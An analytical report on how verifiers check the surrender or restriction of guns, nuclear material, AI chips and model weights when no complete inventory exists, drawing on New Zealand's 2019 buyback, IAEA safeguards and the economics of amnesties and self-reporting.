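# Verifying the surrender or restriction of dangerous capabilities without a complete inventory

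## What can be verified when nobody knows how much is held

In April 2019, less than a month after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand's parliament banned a class of rapid-firing guns and offered to pay owners who handed them in. The police had never kept a register of most of these guns. According to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Auditor-General's overview* (May 2020), no agency knew how many there were, so the police could count the guns handed in but could not tell what share of the total they were.

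Verification means checking that someone has given up, or is limiting, what they agreed to. With a full inventory, this resembles bookkeeping, but often no such inventory exists. Governments and international inspectors have faced this problem with rebel armies' rifles, nerve gas, uranium, and laboratory stocks of dangerous viruses. They would face it again if, after a serious AI incident, a government ordered companies to declare their AI chips (the specialised processors that train and run AI systems) or to withdraw a model's weights (the file of learned numbers that makes a trained model work).

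In all of these cases, the stock is everything of the relevant kind that people hold, whether or not the authorities know of it. A declaration is a holder's statement of what it has or has had. An amnesty is a promise not to prosecute holders who surrender or declare an item by a deadline. A buyback pays holders for what they surrender, whether surrender is compulsory or voluntary. New Zealand ran an amnesty and a buyback together. The verifier is whoever is responsible for checking, such as a police force, a UN mission or a standing inspectorate.

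The surrender rate is the quantity handed in divided by the estimated stock that holders should have handed in, so it is only as good as that estimate. Suppose holders hand in 900 items out of an estimated 1,000, and the estimate could be wrong by 10% in either direction. The surrender rate is 90%, but the true stock is between 900 and 1,100, so holders could still have anywhere from zero to 200 items. Even this modest uncertainty about the stock makes it almost impossible to tell how much remains that can still do harm, and few real estimates are this accurate.

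### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if the items on it are as the holder described them, and complete if it leaves nothing out. These terms come from nuclear inspection, particularly by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. In a training slide, the IAEA links correctness to assurance that no one has diverted the declared material, and completeness to assurance that there is no undeclared material. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2024) finds both tasks in the 1971 text on which the agency's main inspection agreements are based.

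Checking that a declaration is correct may take a long time, but inspectors can finish it by opening each listed container, weighing what is inside and taking a sample. The declaration is complete only if the holder controls nothing that isn't on the list. Inspectors can't prove this by confirming the listed drums, however many there are, because a single undeclared drum in a shed would make the declaration incomplete.

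Evidence that the list is complete therefore has to come mostly from outside it. Sometimes the verifier can learn the total independently, for instance from a factory's output. Checking completeness is then roughly a matter of subtracting what was listed from that total, and the remaining doubt is whether there was a second factory. Otherwise the verifier has to search for unlisted items, and finding none is only as strong as evidence as the search was thorough.

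Suppose inspectors initially think there is a 30% chance that a state has a hidden store. Their search would find an existing store four times out of five, and it finds nothing. The chance that a store exists drops to about 8% (0.3 × 0.2, divided by the sum of 0.3 × 0.2 and 0.7). If the search would have found the store only three times in ten, the chance drops only to 23%. These numbers are invented, and in practice nobody knows the detection rate well. A holder who wants to hide something will also choose the places where inspectors are least likely to find it.

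An incomplete declaration is still some help. *Designing Denuclearization Regimes* (Forden 2018), a guide to planning inspections of a country that is giving up nuclear weapons, treats the declaration as a benchmark against which inspectors compare everything else they gather. The parts of a weapons programme are linked by physics and engineering, and a holder would find it very hard to fake enough of those links consistently. UN inspectors detected Iraq's concealed biological weapons programme through inconsistencies of this kind. Errors in what a holder declares can therefore point to what it left out, so a declaration is worth having even from a holder nobody trusts.

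Nuclear inspectors had the legal authority to check completeness long before they used it. When states negotiated the 1971 text, one proposed limiting inspection to the material a state had reported, and the others rejected the idea. For the next two decades, inspectors still concentrated on declared material at declared sites, one plant at a time. The IAEA has written that the system it had developed by the early 1990s had limited capability to deal with completeness. In 1991, inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear programme in Iraq, which had been under inspection all along. The agency then began to assess each state as a whole, and from 1997 it offered states an "additional protocol", which gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

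Even with that access, inspectors take a long time to judge whether a state's declaration is complete. The Hiroshima Report's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) says that 134 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol in 2022, and that the IAEA concluded for 74 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The IAEA's figures for 2024 were 75 out of 137. For 2025 they were 75 out of 138, according to an Arabic news report, Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*. For the other 63, the agency could confirm only that declared material remained in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. The lack of a broader conclusion does not imply wrongdoing by those states, and the agency's head of inspections has complained of limited resources. Still, the IAEA is probably the most experienced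 inspectorate in the world and works with the holders' consent, yet it has not reached a conclusion about completeness for nearly half of these states. Where it has, the conclusion means that inspectors found no sign of hidden material, which is weaker than proof that there is none.

### Surrender and restriction

Verifiers have to check different things for surrender and restriction. A surrendered item leaves its holder's possession or is destroyed, while a restricted item stays with its holder under a limit on its use, location or quantity.

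To verify a surrender, the verifier has to show that the item received is the item declared and that it is gone for good. After that, the item needs no further monitoring. New Zealand's police verified the surrender of guns about as well as anyone could. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* describes how a machine bent each gun in three places at the collection event, a contractor's software tracked it to the shredder, and staff reconciled the records with the storage crates and checked the shredded metal for recognisable pieces.

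Restriction has no such end point, so the verifier has to keep showing that the item is where it should be and within the limit for as long as the limit lasts. The IAEA's comprehensive safeguards agreements are restrictions. As the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines them, the state accepts inspection of all its material in peaceful nuclear activities so that the agency can verify that none of it goes into weapons. If inspections stop, the assurance weakens over time. In a letter of 29 January, the IAEA (2026) warned Iran that without declarations, status reports and access, it would be unable to conclude that even declared material had not been diverted. Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspection legally untenable. In November 2026, inspectors had still not been able to enter one Iranian enrichment plant or see its design plans (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly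 concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, CNA, 2026).

Many schemes combine surrender and restriction. New Zealand let some owners keep banned guns under a special permit, and others keep guns that an approved gunsmith had permanently altered. The 1996 treaty that makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone requires a state to declare any capability for making nuclear explosives and to destroy the devices it has already made. The state may either destroy the factories or convert them to peaceful work, and the IAEA verifies whichever it chooses.

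Neither surrender nor restriction solves the problem of an incomplete inventory, since both miss undeclared items. Restriction might ease the problem a little, because a holder who is allowed to keep an item loses less by declaring it, and inspectors who return every year have more chances to notice something odd. But a holder under restriction also keeps the skills and equipment to make more, and can break the limit quickly if politics change.

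### Three kinds of holder

Private owners mostly fear losing money or property, or being prosecuted. Most of New Zealand's gun owners had bought their guns lawfully for hunting, sport or pest control, and some of the guns were heirlooms. Such owners leave traces with licensing offices, shops and customs, but how useful these are depends on what the law required officials to record. The Office of the Auditor-General found that New Zealand's earlier rules focused on owners rather than individual guns. Many small dealers also had only basic stock records. If the state discovers that an owner has kept a gun it asked for, it can at least punish them.

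An armed group stands to lose more by disarming, because its weapons protect its members from the other side and are the reason anyone negotiates with it. It seldom keeps records that an outsider can audit, and it may have captured or smuggled many of its weapons. The government that would punish it is its opponent in the war. A threat of prosecution has little force while the group can keep fighting, and may give its leaders a reason to keep their weapons.

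States worry about weakening their defence and about exposing secrets unrelated to the weapons in question. They also produce far more records than anyone else, including plant logs, payrolls, purchase orders and shipping records. Iraq's declaration of December 2002 ran to 11,807 pages. A state can forge or withhold records on the same scale, and no police force has authority over it. The IAEA's governing board can report a state to the UN Security Council, whose members decide what happens next. States vary enormously in their willingness to cooperate. Forden places Iraq at the uncooperative end of the scale and South Africa, whose president announced in 1993 that the country had built and dismantled nuclear weapons, at the other.

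An AI company does not fully fit any of the three. A court can fine it or jail its managers, as with a private owner, but its purchases, electricity bills and computer logs leave a paper trail closer to that of a state. A government that depends on the company may be unwilling to punish it.

### Four kinds of object

The nature of the thing held matters at least as much as the holder.

| Object | Can a verifier count it? | Can a verifier trace it from production? | Can a holder hide it? | Can a holder duplicate it? |
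|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | Yes, one by one | Only where the law required a record of each gun | Easily | Not without a workshop, though owners can convert some legal guns |
| Nuclear and chemical material | By measurement, with some error | Partly, through plant logs and shipments | Small amounts easily, large plants with difficulty | No, but a working plant can make more |
| AI chips | Yes, one by one | Well at the factory, less well after resale | A few easily, a large data centre with difficulty | No |
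| Viruses and model weights | The known copies only | The first copy at best | Very easily | Yes, cheaply |

Counting requires a clear definition of what to count, but a gun's legal category can depend on which parts are fitted. Under New Zealand's old rules, fitting a large magazine to an ordinary semi-automatic moved the gun into a more tightly controlled class. Nuclear material is hard to count for a different reason. Some of it sticks inside an enrichment plant's equipment, so even an honest operator's figures do not quite add up.

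AI chips look fairly promising by comparison. Advanced chips come from very few factories, small workshops cannot make them, and each chip can be in only one place at a time. The weak point is tracking them after the first sale, when they pass through resellers and cloud companies and across borders.

Things that can be copied are different, because a holder can surrender a copy and still have the thing itself. A laboratory that hands over a vial of virus may have another in the freezer, or may grow one. A company that hands over a file of model weights has lost nothing if a second file exists. Destroying a copy in front of an inspector therefore proves very little by itself. The verifier has to show that no other copy survives anywhere, which is the hardest kind of completeness claim to establish.

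### How much confidence is enough

Forden concludes that practical difficulties will almost certainly keep any inspection from reaching complete certainty, since people make honest mistakes and some states deceive. On this view, inspectors should build a coherent technical picture of the whole programme and then look hard for evidence that contradicts it. Deciding when to stop looking is partly a technical judgement and partly a political one. For nuclear programmes, some analysts have proposed the more radical approach of dismantling the known facilities, skipping the long verification, and having foreign scientists work alongside the former weapons scientists to ensure they stay on peaceful projects. Forden objects that this does nothing about unknown facilities, and that each day of joint work gives the country an endorsement it has not earned. The objection seems right where a hidden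 facility could produce a bomb, but it has less force where a small remaining capability would matter little.

A verifier has to judge how confident it can be that little or nothing remains hidden, and whether that confidence is enough given the harm the remainder could do. Whether it is enough depends on how harm grows with quantity. Harm from guns falls roughly in step with the number left in circulation, so a scheme that collects most of them prevents most of the harm, on the optimistic assumption that the people who kept their guns are no more dangerous than the people who gave them up. Nuclear material has a threshold. The IAEA's agreements aim to detect the diversion of "significant quantities", roughly the amount that might make one bomb, and inspectors can tolerate discrepancies well below it. Chips have a threshold too. Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of them, so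 a few missing crates would not be enough, although running an existing model takes far fewer.

A single copy of a virus or a set of model weights is enough to retain the capability. If the holder had ten copies and the verifier watched the destruction of nine, the holder has surrendered 90% of them but can still do everything it could do before.

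## Estimating the stock and reading a surrender rate

The share of guns that holders gave up is worth knowing, unlike the share of viruses or model weights, but calculating it requires an estimate of how many guns there were. Analysts can add up imports and subtract losses, ask households what they own, extrapolate from the guns police seize, or compare two overlapping samples. Most of these methods are least reliable for guns that owners want to keep secret.

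### Imports minus losses

A country that imports most of its guns can use customs records to estimate how many it has. *Estimation of Civilian-held Firearms in New Zealand ([1880] 1997-2024)* (Okur, 2025) does this for New Zealand. It starts with an estimate of one million guns up to 1996, taken from Sir Thomas Thorp's review of gun control for the police minister. It then adds the 638,994 rifles, shotguns and pistols that entered the country from 1997 to 2024 and subtracts the 61,441 guns that owners handed in during buybacks and amnesties, for an estimated total of 1,577,553.

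That total is far less precise than it looks, partly because the one million guns it starts from is the top of a range. Okur reports Thorp's range as 960,000 to 1,000,000, while *4.1 The extent to which evaluation is called for*, from the Royal Commission of Inquiry into the Christchurch attacks, reports it as 700,000 to 1,000,000. Starting from 700,000 would lower the total by 300,000 guns.

Losses matter about as much, since guns rust, break and go missing, mostly without anyone recording it. Okur subtracted 1% once, from the final total, which removes fewer than 16,000 guns. In the research Okur cites, though, 1% is a yearly rate, equivalent to a typical gun lasting a century. Subtracting 1% every year from 1997 would leave about 1.27 million guns, some 300,000 fewer than Okur's total. Nobody really knows whether 1% is right. Aaron Karp of the Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva,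 told Okur that any such figure is a guess, and some researchers use zero. Philip Cook, who studies American gun ownership, applied 1% a year to more than a century of US production and trade data and got a total close to a survey-based one, which gives the rate some support in the US.

The import figures have gaps too. For each type of gun and each year since 2002, Okur compared customs data with police import permits and used the higher figure. Customs recorded no pistols before 2022. In 2008 it recorded 19,232 rifles, while the permit file had 1,036. During the 2019 buyback, Brett Hudson, the opposition's police spokesman, asked why the police had not counted the banned guns from the permits they had issued for every lawful import since 1983 (RNZ 2019). The police might have managed this from the paper originals, with a great deal of work, but the electronic permit file would have missed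 most of the guns.

### Asking households

In 2004–05, interviewers for an international crime survey telephoned a sample of 2,000 New Zealand households, and 16.6% said that someone there owned a gun, down from 24.4% in 1992. Okur gives the response rate for the 2004–05 survey as 49%.

An analyst can estimate the number of guns by multiplying the number of households with a gun by the number of guns in each. At 16.6%, 166,000 of every million households have a gun. If each has five, roughly what licence holders have entered in New Zealand's new register, they hold 830,000 guns. If each has 8.1, the median Chaz Forsyth found in an online survey for a doctoral thesis in 2021, they hold 1.34 million. Forsyth's respondents chose to fill in a questionnaire about guns, so they were probably keener than most owners.

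People who hold a gun illegally have an obvious reason to deny it in a telephone survey. A survey taken before a ban, while the guns are still legal, would avoid some of this underreporting, but a government that legislates within a month of a massacre has no time to run one.

### What the police come across

New Zealand's police seized 5,236 guns from 2020 to 2023 under two commonly used search powers, not counting airguns and imitations, according to yearly tables from the Firearms Safety Authority (2024). Of these, 168 (about 3%) were types that parliament had banned in 2019. If the same share applied to 1.2 million guns across the country, people would still hold nearly 40,000 banned ones.

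The calculation is easy but nearly worthless, because police search people they already suspect, so the guns they seize are not a random sample. A fifth of those guns were cut-down rifles and shotguns, presumably a much larger share than in farmhouses. A hunter who quietly kept a semi-automatic is unlikely to appear in these tables.

Biologists have a method that at first seems to do better. To find out how many fish are in a lake, they catch some, mark them, put them back and fish again later. The share of marked fish in the second catch is an estimate of the share of the whole lake that they caught the first time. This method, capture–recapture, can work for anything with a serial number. If n1 is the size of the first sample, n2 the size of the second and m the number of guns that appear in both, the estimated stock N is

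N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose police see 400 guns in one year and 300 in the next, and 12 guns appear in both samples. Twelve is 4% of 300, so the first 400 were about 4% of the stock, and the estimated total is N = 400 × 300 / 12 = 10,000. With so small an overlap, chance can change the estimate a lot: 8 matches would have given 15,000, and 16 would have given 7,500.

The formula assumes that the stock hardly changes between the samples, and that a gun seen once is no more likely than any other to be seen again. A busy criminal's gun probably is more likely to turn up twice, which inflates m and makes N too low. Guns that never surface are a worse problem, because they don't affect the estimate. If another 40,000 guns sit in attics where police never look, the samples still contain 400 and 300 guns with 12 matches, so the estimate is still 10,000 when the true stock is 50,000. After an amnesty,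 the guns in attics are a large part of what the verifier wants to know about.

New Zealand's police have lists of seized and stolen guns on which someone could try the method. Between October 2012 and the end of 2023, they seized 16,941 guns, including airguns and imitations, and the public reported 7,899 stolen. The lists are in separate databases that classify guns differently, so anyone matching them would need serial numbers. According to a campaigners' press release on Scoop, *Police Omission On The Prevalence Of Homemade Firearms Seized, Raises Questions*, the police did not start compiling data on whether seized guns had serial numbers until October 2018. Stolen guns are also more likely than others to reach people the police search, so the overlap would be too large and the estimate too low.

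### New Zealand's count and its denominators

New Zealand's buyback ran from 13 July to 20 December 2019 and included 605 local collection events. Owners had handed in or modified 61,332 items by 13 February 2020, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's audit chapter on how the police ran the scheme (*Part 3*).

One sentence in that chapter describes the 61,332 as firearms and parts, which is almost certainly a mistake. If the figure included parts, it couldn't be used to work out what share of the guns came in. The overview by the Office of the Auditor-General calls them all firearms, and the police counted parts separately. New Zealand Police's *Police praise firearms owners' response to the buy-back* (2019), released the morning after the deadline, reports 56,250 guns handed in, 2,717 guns modified and 194,245 parts. The police minister's breakdown, in Scoop's *Gun buyback over,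 next phase underway*, reaches 60,907 guns by adding dealers' stock and rare guns awaiting valuation, and it also lists parts separately. The 61,332 does include guns that a gunsmith modified and the owner kept, so a few thousand of them were compliant but not surrendered.

The denominator is much less certain. The police multiplied an estimate of all the guns in the country by a guess at the share the new law banned. They did this twice in the weeks after the attacks, and the accounting firm KPMG did it again in June using the police's volumes. The Council of Licensed Firearms Owners (COLFO), which represents gun owners, worked from customs data and the records of 11 distributors. Scoop's *COLFO Confirms Number of Banned Firearms in NZ* (2019), published five days before the deadline, gives COLFO's estimates as a stock of 170,000 and a surrender rate of 28% so far.

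| Estimate | Low | High | Rate implied by 61,332 guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police, 20 March 2019 | 54,910 | 172,525 | 36% to 112% |
| Police, 2 April 2019 | 60,000 | 240,000 | 26% to 102% |
| KPMG, 7 June 2019 | 56,021 | 173,636 | 35% to 109% |
| COLFO, 15 December 2019 | 170,000 | 170,000 | 36% |

The lowest estimates of the stock were too low, because they imply that owners handed in more than existed. The other estimates leave the true surrender rate almost anywhere from about a quarter upwards. The Office of the Auditor-General declined to draw any conclusion about how many owners had complied.

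For the March estimate, the police guessed that the ban covered between 5% and 20% of the country's 758,811 rifles. That guess accounts for 113,821 of the 117,615 guns between the low and high totals, so a better count of rifles would hardly have narrowed the range. COLFO's approach is better in principle, because distributors ought to know which models they sold. But COLFO was also arguing that the police had recovered few of the banned guns, and a high estimate of the total supported that argument.

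The National Party (2024), which was in opposition during the buyback, also picked from the range. It said that as many as 180,000 illegal guns could still be in circulation, which is the police's highest estimate minus the guns collected. Subtracting the guns collected from the lowest estimate gives a negative number.

### Why the economists had low confidence

The police asked the New Zealand Institute of Economic Research, an independent consultancy, to review the estimates. It had medium confidence in the total number of guns but low confidence in the banned share, so it had low confidence in the number of banned guns, which is the product of the two.

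One reason was that an owner could turn a legal gun into a banned one by fitting a large magazine, and nobody regulated the sale of those magazines before the ban. Two identical rifles from the same shipment could therefore differ in legal status depending on what their owners had bought since, so even perfect import records would not have shown which rifles were banned.

The police knew even less about parts than about guns. In its cost analysis of the scheme, New Zealand Police (2019) assumed that owners would hand in one magazine with each banned gun. Owners handed in about three and a half parts per gun. Not all of these were magazines, but the stock of parts was evidently large. Some owners may have kept parts that would convert a gun they still legally hold into a banned one.

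The economists' other reason was that customs categories do not match the ban. The tariff codes Okur lists separate shotguns from rifles, and .22 rifles from larger ones. None distinguishes semi-automatic from bolt-action rifles, or depends on how many rounds a gun holds.

The institute thought that the police could, with significant investment, improve their estimate of all guns, but that confidence in the estimate of banned guns would stay low. Two years after the audit, New Zealand Police's *Progress in addressing audit findings from the 2020 firearms buy-back and amnesty* reported that, for this reason, the police had done no further work on the baseline.

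### The guns on file

The police did have records for one group of guns. Before the ban, anyone who owned a military-style semi-automatic needed a special endorsement on their gun licence, and the police had 15,037 of these guns on file. The Office of the Auditor-General reported that owners had handed in 10,009 of them, or 67%, by 20 February 2020. Another 4,211 were going through the dealers' buyback, a special valuation or an application to keep the gun. The police were following up the remaining 817.

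The audit's figure of 95% collected or accounted for combines the guns handed in with the guns being processed. It is not a surrender rate, since some owners would be allowed to keep their guns. It is still a much better result than the police could show for any other banned gun, and they achieved it by working through a list of names. RNZ (2019) reported in December that the police had contacted every licence holder with one of these guns on file, and that 851 people held the 1,228 guns still unresolved. Two months later the number was down to 817. When the police have only a gap between two estimates, they don't know whom to contact.

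The file had errors in both directions. At different times the police counted from 13,175 to 15,037 guns in it. They later explained that some guns were listed twice because, when they were sold, they were added to the buyer's licence but not removed from the seller's. Other owners had declared that a gun had been converted to an ordinary type and then sold it, after which the police could not track it. Thorp had estimated in 1997 that New Zealanders owned 20,000 to 30,000 military-style semi-automatics, so thousands may never have been on file. If the true number was 25,000, the 10,009 handed in were 40% of them.

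Neither the 67% nor the 95% is a reliable estimate for the unrecorded guns. Owners on file knew the police had their names, and presumably many complied for that reason. Owners not on file could keep a gun with far less risk that the police would come asking for it.

### What the register and later seizures have added

New Zealand opened a register of individual guns in June 2023, and licence holders have until 2028 to enter theirs. New Zealand Police's *NZ gaining a complete picture of all lawfully-held firearms* (2026) reports that 63% of licence holders had registered 683,435 guns after three years. The Firearms Safety Authority's *Licensing and Registry Snapshot* (2026) gives a total of 703,894 at the end of July. The police expect 1.1 million by the deadline, assuming the remaining licence holders own about five guns each, like those who have already registered. This estimate may be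 a little high. Owners have to register when they buy or sell a gun, so the most active ones probably registered first.

Even so, 1.1 million is nearly half a million below Okur's estimate of lawful imports. Some of the missing guns may have worn out or gone abroad, and some are surely held by people without licences. Deducting losses every year, rather than deducting 1% once, brings the import estimate down to about 1.27 million. That is much closer to 1.1 million, so the single deduction was probably a mistake. Nobody can tell from the gap how many of the missing guns are banned.

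The register will not directly reveal banned guns kept without permission either, because their owners will not enter them. Scoop's *Firearms Registry Cracks 400,000th Firearm* reports that nearly nine in ten registered guns were standard hunting and farming types. The register should be far more useful for any future ban, and it survived a change of law. A new Arms Act took effect in September 2026 and moved gun regulation from the police to a separate agency, as New Zealand Government's *New firearms system takes effect* (2026) describes. Otago Daily Times' *So near but so far from unanimity on firearms reform*, a column on the bill, quotes an opposition MP crediting government members with keeping the register and the limits on semi-automatics.

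Seizures are more direct evidence of what remains, but there are few of them. Police seized 67 guns of the banned types in 2020, 40 in 2021, 28 in 2022 and 33 in 2023, according to the Firearms Safety Authority's tables. So some banned guns had not been surrendered, unless all of those seized had entered the country or been converted to a banned type since the ban. The decline could mean that fewer guns remained, that police searched less or that owners hid them better. Total gun seizures also fell by 28% over the same years. The police called their seizure data limited in Newshub's *Gun lobbyists question need for Firearms Registry after official data on seizures* (2024), saying that frontline staff had never had to record legal firearms. Seizure counts this small can't establish the size of the hidden stock, since a few dozen a year could come from 5,000 guns or from 100,000.

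### Australia and the meaning of a fifth

Australia banned most semi-automatic guns after the Port Arthur massacre of 1996 and ran a buyback in 1996–97. Critics still call the buyback a failure. In *Don't Count on American Compliance With Gun Confiscation*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, Swearer (2020) cites several reports from the early 2000s to claim that only about 20% of the banned guns were surrendered. She adds that a later government report put the number of illegal guns in civilian hands at 260,000, and that Australia has had to offer repeated amnesties.

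The two figures are hard to fit together. If the 260,000 guns were the 80% that owners kept, the banned stock would have been 325,000 and the buyback would have collected only 65,000. New Zealand collected nearly that many with a fifth of Australia's population. Both figures could be right if later amnesties had already brought in most of the guns owners first kept, but that would mean those amnesties worked rather well. A likelier explanation is that the 260,000 includes guns the 1996 ban did not affect, such as stolen or smuggled ones.

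What the 20% means depends on the stock it is measured against. Surrendering 20% of the banned guns would be a poor result, but surrendering 20% of all guns in Australia, legal and banned, could be a very good one. If the ban covered a quarter of all guns, owners would have given up 80% of what the law required. A surrender rate should therefore be quoted with the stock it was calculated from.

Without a breakdown by type, the totals from the later amnesties provide little information about the guns banned in 1996. A government that keeps offering them thinks that illegal guns remain, but people can use an amnesty to hand in a gun that was always illegal, or one they inherited and never licensed.

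### What a scheme should publish

The Office of the Auditor-General's *Part 5* recommended that New Zealand's police improve their information about guns and owners, and the audit also asked them to find out how far owners had complied. The police could have given Parliament a more useful answer than one total with the figures they already had. Subtracting the guns on file from the count and from the estimates gives a separate line for the unrecorded ones:

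| Group | Handed in or modified | Estimated stock | Surrender rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military-style semi-automatics on file | 10,009 | 13,175 to 15,037 | 67% to 76% |
| Other banned guns | about 51,300 | 42,000 to 225,000 | 23% to 100% |
| Parts and magazines | 194,245 | no estimate | cannot be calculated |

Modified guns should have their own column, since the owner still has the gun and may have kept the parts to change it back. Each range should be listed with the method used to estimate it, so that a reader who thinks the ban covered 10% of rifles, rather than 5% or 20%, can recalculate it. Without the method, people may pick whichever end of the range suits them.

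The estimate should also come out before the deadline, when nobody yet knows which denominator will make the scheme look most successful. A register makes an early estimate much easier. New South Wales has more than a million guns on its register. Orange City Life's *Buyback looms as premier backs 'good people' with guns* reports that, before the state's 2026 buyback opened, the state estimated that owners could surrender up to 274,000 guns. That figure excludes unregistered guns, so the state will still need a separate estimate for those.

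## Why holders come forward: amnesty, payment and expected punishment

New Zealand gun owners were probably more willing to give up a banned gun that the police had on record, because they expected the police to ask about it. Economists who study crime and tax evasion have a simple way to work out how much that expectation should matter and how far a payment can replace it.

### The holder's decision

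Suppose the state pays b for a gun. Handing it in costs the owner c, in time, travel and any worry about dealing with the police, while keeping it is worth v. An owner who keeps the gun runs a risk p that the police will find it. The penalty is then F, which counts fines, a lost licence and time in prison, all converted into money. The average loss from that risk is pF, so surrender pays when

b − c ≥ v − pF

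If b is 1,000 and c is 100, the owner gains 900 by handing in the gun. If v is 1,500 and F is 20,000, keeping it is worth 1,500 − 20,000p, so handing it in is the better choice once p exceeds 3%. Here p covers the whole time the owner expects to keep the gun, so over ten years 3% is a risk of about 0.3% a year. Without the payment, p would have to exceed 8%. An owner who values the gun at 5,000 would keep it despite the payment unless p were at least 20.5%.

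In the table, three owners face the same payment and the same penalty, and only p differs. The numbers are invented.

| Owner | Chance of discovery (p) | Gain from surrender | Gain from keeping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On file | 50% | 900 | −8,500 | Surrender |
| At break-even | 3% | 900 | 900 | Either |
| Not on file | 0.5% | 900 | 1,400 | Keep |

When the state has no inventory, most holders are in the bottom row. To persuade them to come forward, it would have to raise the payment to 1,500 or the penalty to 120,000. It could hardly offer the extra 500 only to owners it had no record of, so it would have to pay everyone more, including people who would have come forward anyway. The state can announce a penalty of 120,000 without spending anything, but a court may refuse to impose it for keeping an old rifle.

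People comply more than this arithmetic predicts. In *Explaining Tax Compliance*, Alm (1996) reports that the US tax authority audited less than 1% of individual returns, and even the penalty for fraud was only 75% of the unpaid tax. At those rates, someone who hides 1,000 of tax gains about 980 on average, yet most people pay most of what they owe. Part of the reason is surely that employers withhold tax from wages, which leaves many people little chance to cheat. Alm also argues that many people act as if a small risk were larger than it is, and that many think evasion is wrong. He suspects that social norms matter most, partly because he can think of no other reason why countries with similar tax systems have very different levels of compliance.

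In the model, a bad conscience lowers v, the value of keeping the gun. If it lowers v by 500, the break-even p falls from 3% to 0.5%, and the owner in the bottom row becomes just willing to surrender. Some owners who face almost no risk of discovery will therefore come forward, but they are likely to be the most law-abiding.

### Other differences between recorded and unrecorded holders

The difference in p is large enough to explain unequal compliance, but New Zealand's two groups of owners differed in other ways. Owners on file had applied for a special endorsement, so they were used to dealing with the police and had more to lose if their licence was revoked. The police contacted them individually, so they could not easily miss the deadline or overlook that the ban covered their gun. Some of the other owners may not have realised that a large magazine had made their gun illegal. A few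 had probably kept their guns off file deliberately, and they would have resisted surrender more than most owners at any given risk.

An experiment can vary the risk of discovery while holding the rest of the decision constant. In *Audit Certainty, Audit Productivity, and Taxpayer Compliance*, Alm and McKee told some participants that they would be audited, so the others could work out that they would not be. Compliance rose in the first group and fell in the second, and it fell overall. More effective audits increased compliance only among people who expected to be audited.

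This suggests that p alone can produce a gap between recorded and unrecorded holders. It also suggests a risk in writing to everyone on an incomplete list, because people who receive no letter can infer that they are not on it. The effect would probably be weaker outside the laboratory, where an owner who hears nothing can't be sure of being safe.

### Lighter penalties for people who report themselves

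The standard economic case for going easier on people who report themselves comes from Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). They start with someone who has already done something harmful and benefited from it. If this person stays silent, the authorities examine them with probability p and, if they are examined, impose a penalty F. If the person confesses, they pay a smaller, certain penalty r and nobody examines them. Confessing is worthwhile when r is no greater than pF, the expected penalty for staying silent.

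The state can set the penalty for confessing, r, equal to the expected penalty for staying silent, pF. If the full penalty F is 20,000 and the chance of being caught p is 5%, r is 1,000. Anyone deciding whether to commit the offence faces an expected penalty of 1,000 with or without the offer, so the offer does not encourage more offences. The authorities save the cost of examining everyone who confesses. People who dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known amount instead of risking the full penalty.

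The argument depends on three conditions. The authorities have to keep examining people who stay silent, or nobody has a reason to confess. The discount for confessing should shrink as the evidence grows, from 19,000 when p is 5% to 4,000 once investigators have raised p to 80%. The authorities also have to find offenders by examining people one by one. The argument does not apply to a police officer watching a road, who has to stand there however many drivers confess to speeding.

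Handling confessions also costs money. Suppose examining one person costs 5,000, collecting one payment costs 200, and the chance of being examined, p, is 3%. Each confession saves an average of 150 in examinations, but 97% of those who confess would never have been found, and collecting from them adds an average of 194 per confession, so the scheme loses money. A low p is normal when there is no inventory. For dangerous items this objection is rather weak, because the state cares more about getting the item than about saving on inspections.

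Guns also differ from Kaplow and Shavell's simplest case because the owner still benefits from keeping the gun. With v at 1,500, c at 100 and p at 5%, the expected penalty is 1,000, but surrender would cost the owner 1,600. Even with complete forgiveness, the owner would be 600 worse off by surrendering, and the state would have to pay that difference. A promise not to prosecute should therefore work better for things people no longer want than for things they still use.

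Complete forgiveness also gives people less reason not to commit the offence if they expect to escape all punishment by confessing. A penalty equal to pF avoids this problem. The problem was minor in New Zealand, where most owners had bought their guns lawfully, but it matters more where the original purchase was a crime or where holders could acquire more.

Kaplow and Shavell also give several reasons why many people still don't confess. The discount may be too small, which they think is common in practice. Some people underestimate the risk or the penalty, and others don't know they have broken a rule, like a firm unaware that a chemical it uses is on a regulated list. Others know that their chance of discovery is unusually low, which would describe many owners of unrecorded guns.

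### Waiting for the next amnesty

Hiding an item is safer from the start if the holder expects another amnesty, because they can watch for signs that the authorities are getting closer and come forward next time.

Suppose hiding income would save someone 1,000 in tax, and discovery would cost them 12,000. The chance of discovery is equally likely to turn out to be 1% or 19%. If there is no way to confess, the average risk is 10%, and the expected penalty of 1,200 exceeds the tax saved, so hiding the income isn't worthwhile. Now suppose the person can confess for 1,100 once they know which risk they face. At 1% they stay silent and gain 880 on average, and at 19% they confess and lose 100. The average of the two is a gain of 390, so hiding the income is now worthwhile.

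Langenmayr (2015), in *Voluntary Disclosure of Evaded Taxes*, models tax evasion in this way and adds a moral cost that differs between people. Those with the highest moral cost never evade, and those with the lowest evade and never confess. People in between evade, then confess if the risk of discovery turns out to be high. Some of them would not have evaded if there had been no way to confess.

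US states ran so many tax amnesties that residents had good reason to expect more. Leonard and Zeckhauser (1986), in *Amnesty, Enforcement and Tax Policy*, counted twenty states that had held one in the previous four years. They saw benefits, including revenue that would probably have gone uncollected otherwise, but warned that an amnesty can reduce compliance by making the next one seem more likely. Torgler and Schaltegger (2004), in *Tax Amnesty and Political Participation*, reported more than 60 state programmes since 1982. They cite a survey of 43 amnesties up to 1997, none of which raised more than 2.6% of total tax revenue.

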